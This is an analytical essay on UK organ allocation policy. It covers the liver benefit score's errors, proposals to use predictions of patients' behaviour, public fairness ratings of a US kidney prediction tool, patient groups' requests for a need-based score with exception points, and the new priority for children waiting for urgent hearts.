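An earlier set of surveys, *Public Attitudes Toward Contemporary Issues in Liver Allocation* (2019), found little public support for allocating livers solely by the risk of dying on the waiting list. This fits the UK answers, in which people wanted several factors to count. Neither result shows how much weight each factor should get, such as how many years of life gained should outweigh a month's difference in urgency.

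### Predicting what patients will do

A more accurate benefit score might include predictions about patients' behaviour that they would resent. A new liver can fail because the patient stops taking anti-rejection drugs, and a return to heavy drinking is the strongest available predictor of death after a transplant. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) argue that allocators should use such predictions if they are accurate enough.

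They compare two patients who both have twice the usual risk of rejecting a new liver. One has an immune system that is likely to attack it, and the other is unlikely to take the medication. If a benefit score may count the first patient's risk, they see no good moral reason to ignore the second's, because the liver is equally likely to fail in both.

One objection to using predicted behaviour to allocate transplants is that it punishes people for something they haven't done, and a patient who dies because of a prediction never gets the chance to prove it wrong. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues largely accept that it is hard to hold people responsible for future behaviour, but they think the argument from benefit still holds without blame. They also point out that UK transplant teams already make such judgements when deciding who may join the list, since under the guidelines they should select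 people who are likely to attend follow-up and unlikely to return to harmful drinking.

Another objection is that behaviour is too hard to predict. One reply is that a model of harmful drinking after a transplant had an AUC of 0.69 when tested on outside data, and MELD's AUC is only about 0.7. But a low AUC for MELD could equally be a reason to replace MELD. The drinking model was right about 82% of the patients it flagged, so if flagged patients lost priority, 18 in every 100 of them would lose it for drinking that would never happen.

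Predictions of behaviour could also work against disadvantaged groups. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues reply that medical predictions can do the same, and that allocators can remove inputs that correlate with ethnicity and monitor the results. The UK score may already reflect future drug use unintentionally, because hepatitis C is one of its inputs and people who have it are more likely to have injected drugs. A model of future drinking would probably also lower the priority of people with alcohol-related liver disease as a group, which would make it resemble a disease-group rule.

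Of the same 172 people, 92% agreed that the patient with the higher risk should get lower priority when the prediction concerned the immune system, but only 70% agreed when it concerned medication. Most also wanted to consider future drinking (77%), but few wanted to consider future crime (25%) or contribution to society (21%).

The wording probably affected the result. Both versions of the question described a genetic test whose predictions were right 90% of the time. No existing model of behaviour is known to be that accurate, and a genetic test makes failing to take medication sound outside the patient's control, which blurs the difference the question was meant to measure.

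The argument also depends on ranking patients by benefit or utility. Under a rule based only on need, what a patient might do after the transplant does not affect their place in the queue.

### Fairness ratings for kidney predictions

Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, asked members of the public to judge a prediction tool that the United Network for Organ Sharing introduced in the US in 2023 to help surgeons decide whether to accept a kidney. The tool predicts how long the patient would wait for another good offer and the chance that they would die first.

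The team recruited 85 people online and kept 83. Each person saw ten donors, each with ten possible recipients, along with the tool's predictions and the surgeon's decision. In one example, a 24-year-old would wait six months for another offer and had a 1% chance of dying first. A 76-year-old would wait 32 months and had a 23% chance of dying first. Participants rated how fair the tool was, from 1 to 7, between older and younger patients, women and men, and Black patients and others.

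The published results are 7 ("completely fair") for sex and race, and 1 ("completely unfair") for age. These are not average ratings. They come from a model that assumes each person judges fairness by combining three measures:

- Independence: the predictions are distributed in the same way in both groups.
- Separation: they are distributed in the same way among patients for whom the surgeon made the same decision.
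- Sufficiency: patients with the same prediction get the same decision, whatever their group.

Separation and sufficiency usually compare predictions with what happened to people. Here they use surgeons' decisions instead, so a tool that shared the surgeons' biases could do well on both criteria.

Telukunta and colleagues report a strong preference for separation and sufficiency. The weights for race fit this description (0.14 for independence, 0.44 for separation and 0.42 for sufficiency), but those for sex were 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40, which is close to no preference. The published formula rescales the three gaps relative to each other before combining them, so the predicted rating would be the same if every gap were ten times as large. The exact scores of 7 and 1 are therefore not very reliable, though the measured gaps were much larger for age than for sex or race.

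The paper recommends that the tool's operator explain to the public why differences by age are medically justified. They may be justified, since older patients do tend to die sooner. But the recommendation assumes that people who call the tool unfair have misunderstood it, when some may understand it well and still object. Only 6% of participants were over 60, so the survey is weak evidence of what older patients think.

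### What patient groups asked for

On 14 April 2025, seven patient groups sent the UK review a joint response, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). Another 103 people signed it within a week. The groups accepted that fewer people had died waiting under the scheme, and that NHSBT had never meant it to equalise waiting times. They asked the review to:

- look again at how the score weights age
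- consider the years gained beyond the five-year cap
- count quality of life, and monitor it routinely
- publish the calculation in a form that patients can follow, after peer review
- publish the results of the consultation itself.

They also wanted to discuss whether centres should go on choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

Of all the requests, the one to consider quality of life was the least likely to have come from registry data. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, had waited over three years and by the second year was too ill to work or do anything but nap on the sofa. Another had primary biliary cholangitis and itched so badly that sleep was almost impossible. Those years count as successes in a score based on days alive.

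Counting quality of life could change the ranking considerably. In the earlier example, a 30-year-old would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, a gain of 1.0 year, while a 65-year-old would live 2.0 and 4.3, a gain of 2.3 years. If a year on the list is worth 0.4 of a healthy year for both of them, and a year with a new liver 0.9, the older patient's gain becomes 3.07 (0.9 × 4.3 − 0.4 × 2.0) and the younger patient's 2.65 (0.9 × 4.5 − 0.4 × 3.5). The older patient still ranks first, but the gain is 16% larger than the younger patient's instead of 130% larger.

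Of course, I chose 0.4 and 0.9 for the example.

Real values would be harder to find. PSC Support and the review agree that no validated tool exists for measuring quality of life in this setting, and patients would know that their answers affected their place in the queue. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), a working group is developing a questionnaire for transplant patients to report their own outcomes, though not to rank them.

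### A score based on need

NHSBT presented draft recommendations at two webinars on 23 September 2025, which PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) advertised to patients and families. The final report does not appear to be public. The fullest public account is the charity's response to draft 11.2, PSC Support's *NLOS*, published six days after the webinars. According to that response, the review recommended:

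- a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
- no use of age as an "unadjusted variable"
- a single system for chronic liver disease, cancer and the rarer conditions that now have a separate list
- standard exception points for certain diagnoses
- an appeals process, to start immediately
- a tool that lets people calculate priority scores
- a design that NHSBT can change quickly when evidence or indications change.

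Patients would probably lose few years of life if the scheme allocated by need instead of benefit, since the two rules gave almost the same results in NHSBT's 2013 simulation. The rules for joining the list already exclude many people who would gain little, because patients must be more likely to live five years with a transplant than without one.

But the change wouldn't remove the score's known errors by itself. The mistake about cancer and most of the gap between age groups came from M1, the model of survival on the waiting list, and a score based on need also models that survival. A new version of M1 with the same data and structure could repeat both errors. Any improvement would have to come from the other recommendations and from a formula simple enough for people to check.

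The recommendation's wording on age allows several approaches. NHSBT could leave age out, despite the risk to older patients. It could also keep age but limit how much it can change a patient's ranking, or count it only where it changes the meaning of a blood test. PSC Support backs the recommendation because the review links the long waits of people with PSC, who are often young, to the weighting of age.

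### Priority by diagnosis, this time on purpose

Exception points give everyone with a given diagnosis the same bonus, so adopting them would deliberately bring back disease-group priority in the UK. The US has used exception points for HCC since 2002.

The UK never entirely gave up disease groups. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Registration process for non-standard liver indication requests* (2026), a staff procedure that took effect in March 2026, is still organised by diagnosis, with sections on a cancer of the bile ducts and on severe alcohol-associated hepatitis. The change would be that a committee publicly chooses how much a diagnosis counts. Under the 2018 score, the priority of cancer patients depended on coefficients and baseline years whose combined effect nobody had intended.

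For cancer, registry data can guide the number of points, because a committee can look for the number that equalises the risk of dying or becoming too ill. For PSC, that method may give few or no points, since M1 usually predicts a comparatively low risk of death for people with PSC. Points for PSC would have to be based mostly on years of poor health, interrupted careers and delayed families, and registry data cannot show how to weigh those against a death.

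This makes the points open to lobbying. PSC Support says it is "imperative" to identify disadvantaged groups "like those with PSC" before the new system starts and to award them exception points. The request is reasonable, but there is nobody to make it for patients whose condition is rare and has no charity. A committee could reduce this problem by publishing the criteria for points before it considers any diagnosis.

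Appeals would let doctors correct the score for individual patients, as most of the British survey participants wanted. In American heart allocation, however, many candidates get a higher status by exception, and review boards rarely refuse. If appeals became that common in the UK, the score would have little influence on allocation, and patients whose doctors write good appeals would have an advantage over the others.

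PSC Support also wants centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until there is proof that the new system doesn't disadvantage anyone unfairly. It calls those livers a lifeline for some people with PSC. The transplant figures support this, since younger adults received a growing share of these livers after 2018.

### The case for keeping a benefit score

Supporters of the benefit score point out that livers are scarce, and that a liver given to a patient who will die soon after the operation could have given somebody else many years of life. Ranking by need does not take this into account, and its critics consider the result an unacceptable waste.

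They can also point to the fall in waiting-list deaths that Allen and colleagues reported, which benefited older patients most. On this view, the long waits of younger patients are a real harm, but a smaller one than the deaths the scheme prevented.

A supporter could add that the errors were fixable, since NHSBT has already corrected some of them. A benefit score also counts a diagnosis only to the extent that it changes the prediction, so no group gains by campaigning.

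These are good arguments for counting survival after a transplant if it can be predicted well, but at present nobody can do that, at least among patients who are fit enough to be on the list. M2 is poor at distinguishing recipients who will live longer from those who will die sooner, so the part of the formula that separates benefit from need contributes little. The case would be much stronger with a model that could identify in advance the 15% or so of recipients who die within five years.

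### Implementation so far

In December 2025, the medical director of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-authored the audit that exposed the error about cancer, and Mumford heads NHSBT's statistical work on transplants. A month earlier, NHSBT's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) had reported that statisticians were studying the effects of the recommendations to ensure that "no patients are disadvantaged". With a fixed number of livers, any new ranking will move some people down, so a more realistic aim would be that no group loses without a good reason.

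NHSBT does not appear to have published a replacement formula or a start date. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 made only small changes, such as letting a centre accept four livers at one time instead of three. PSC Support complains that NHSBT has left some agreed changes to the scheme undone for more than five years, and wants them finished before or alongside the redesign. Part of the delay may be technical, since NHSBT is also replacing the computer systems it uses to offer organs.

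### Children and adult hearts

NHSBT has changed a simpler group rule more quickly. Hearts from donors aged 16 or over used to go to adults with urgent need before children with urgent need. Older children and teenagers can often use an adult heart, and child donors are rare. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Nearly a quarter of children waiting for an organ transplant* (2019) reported that children waited on average more than two and a half times as long as adults for an urgent heart.

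After doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital asked for a review, a working group produced NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025). The group found that 19% of children listed for an urgent heart between 2018 and 2023 died within a year, compared with 12% of adults. The youngest and smallest children, who can't use adult hearts, were the most likely to die. The group expected that giving older children more adult hearts would leave more small hearts for these children.

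The working group also concluded that an allocation rule may legally use age if there is a clinical justification. Its members thought that the public might want children to come before adults, but they cited no survey. They rejected one option, although it was easy to implement, because it would have put urgent children ahead of adults in the most urgent category, which they considered unfair. Another option would have ranked everyone by waiting time, but hearts would then have travelled further and spent longer without a blood supply.

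On 2 December 2026, NHSBT announced that urgent children would get priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). NHSBT expects heart transplants in children to rise by a third. By then, urgent children were waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults, and doctors, families and MPs had pressed for a change. It is unclear from the article whether children will also go ahead of the most urgent adults.

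The new rule doesn't require predictions for individual patients. Children on the list die more often than adults and have more years to lose, so ranking by either need or years gained favours them as a group. The liver committee has a harder problem, because older patients are more likely to die waiting for a transplant but younger patients have more years to gain from one.
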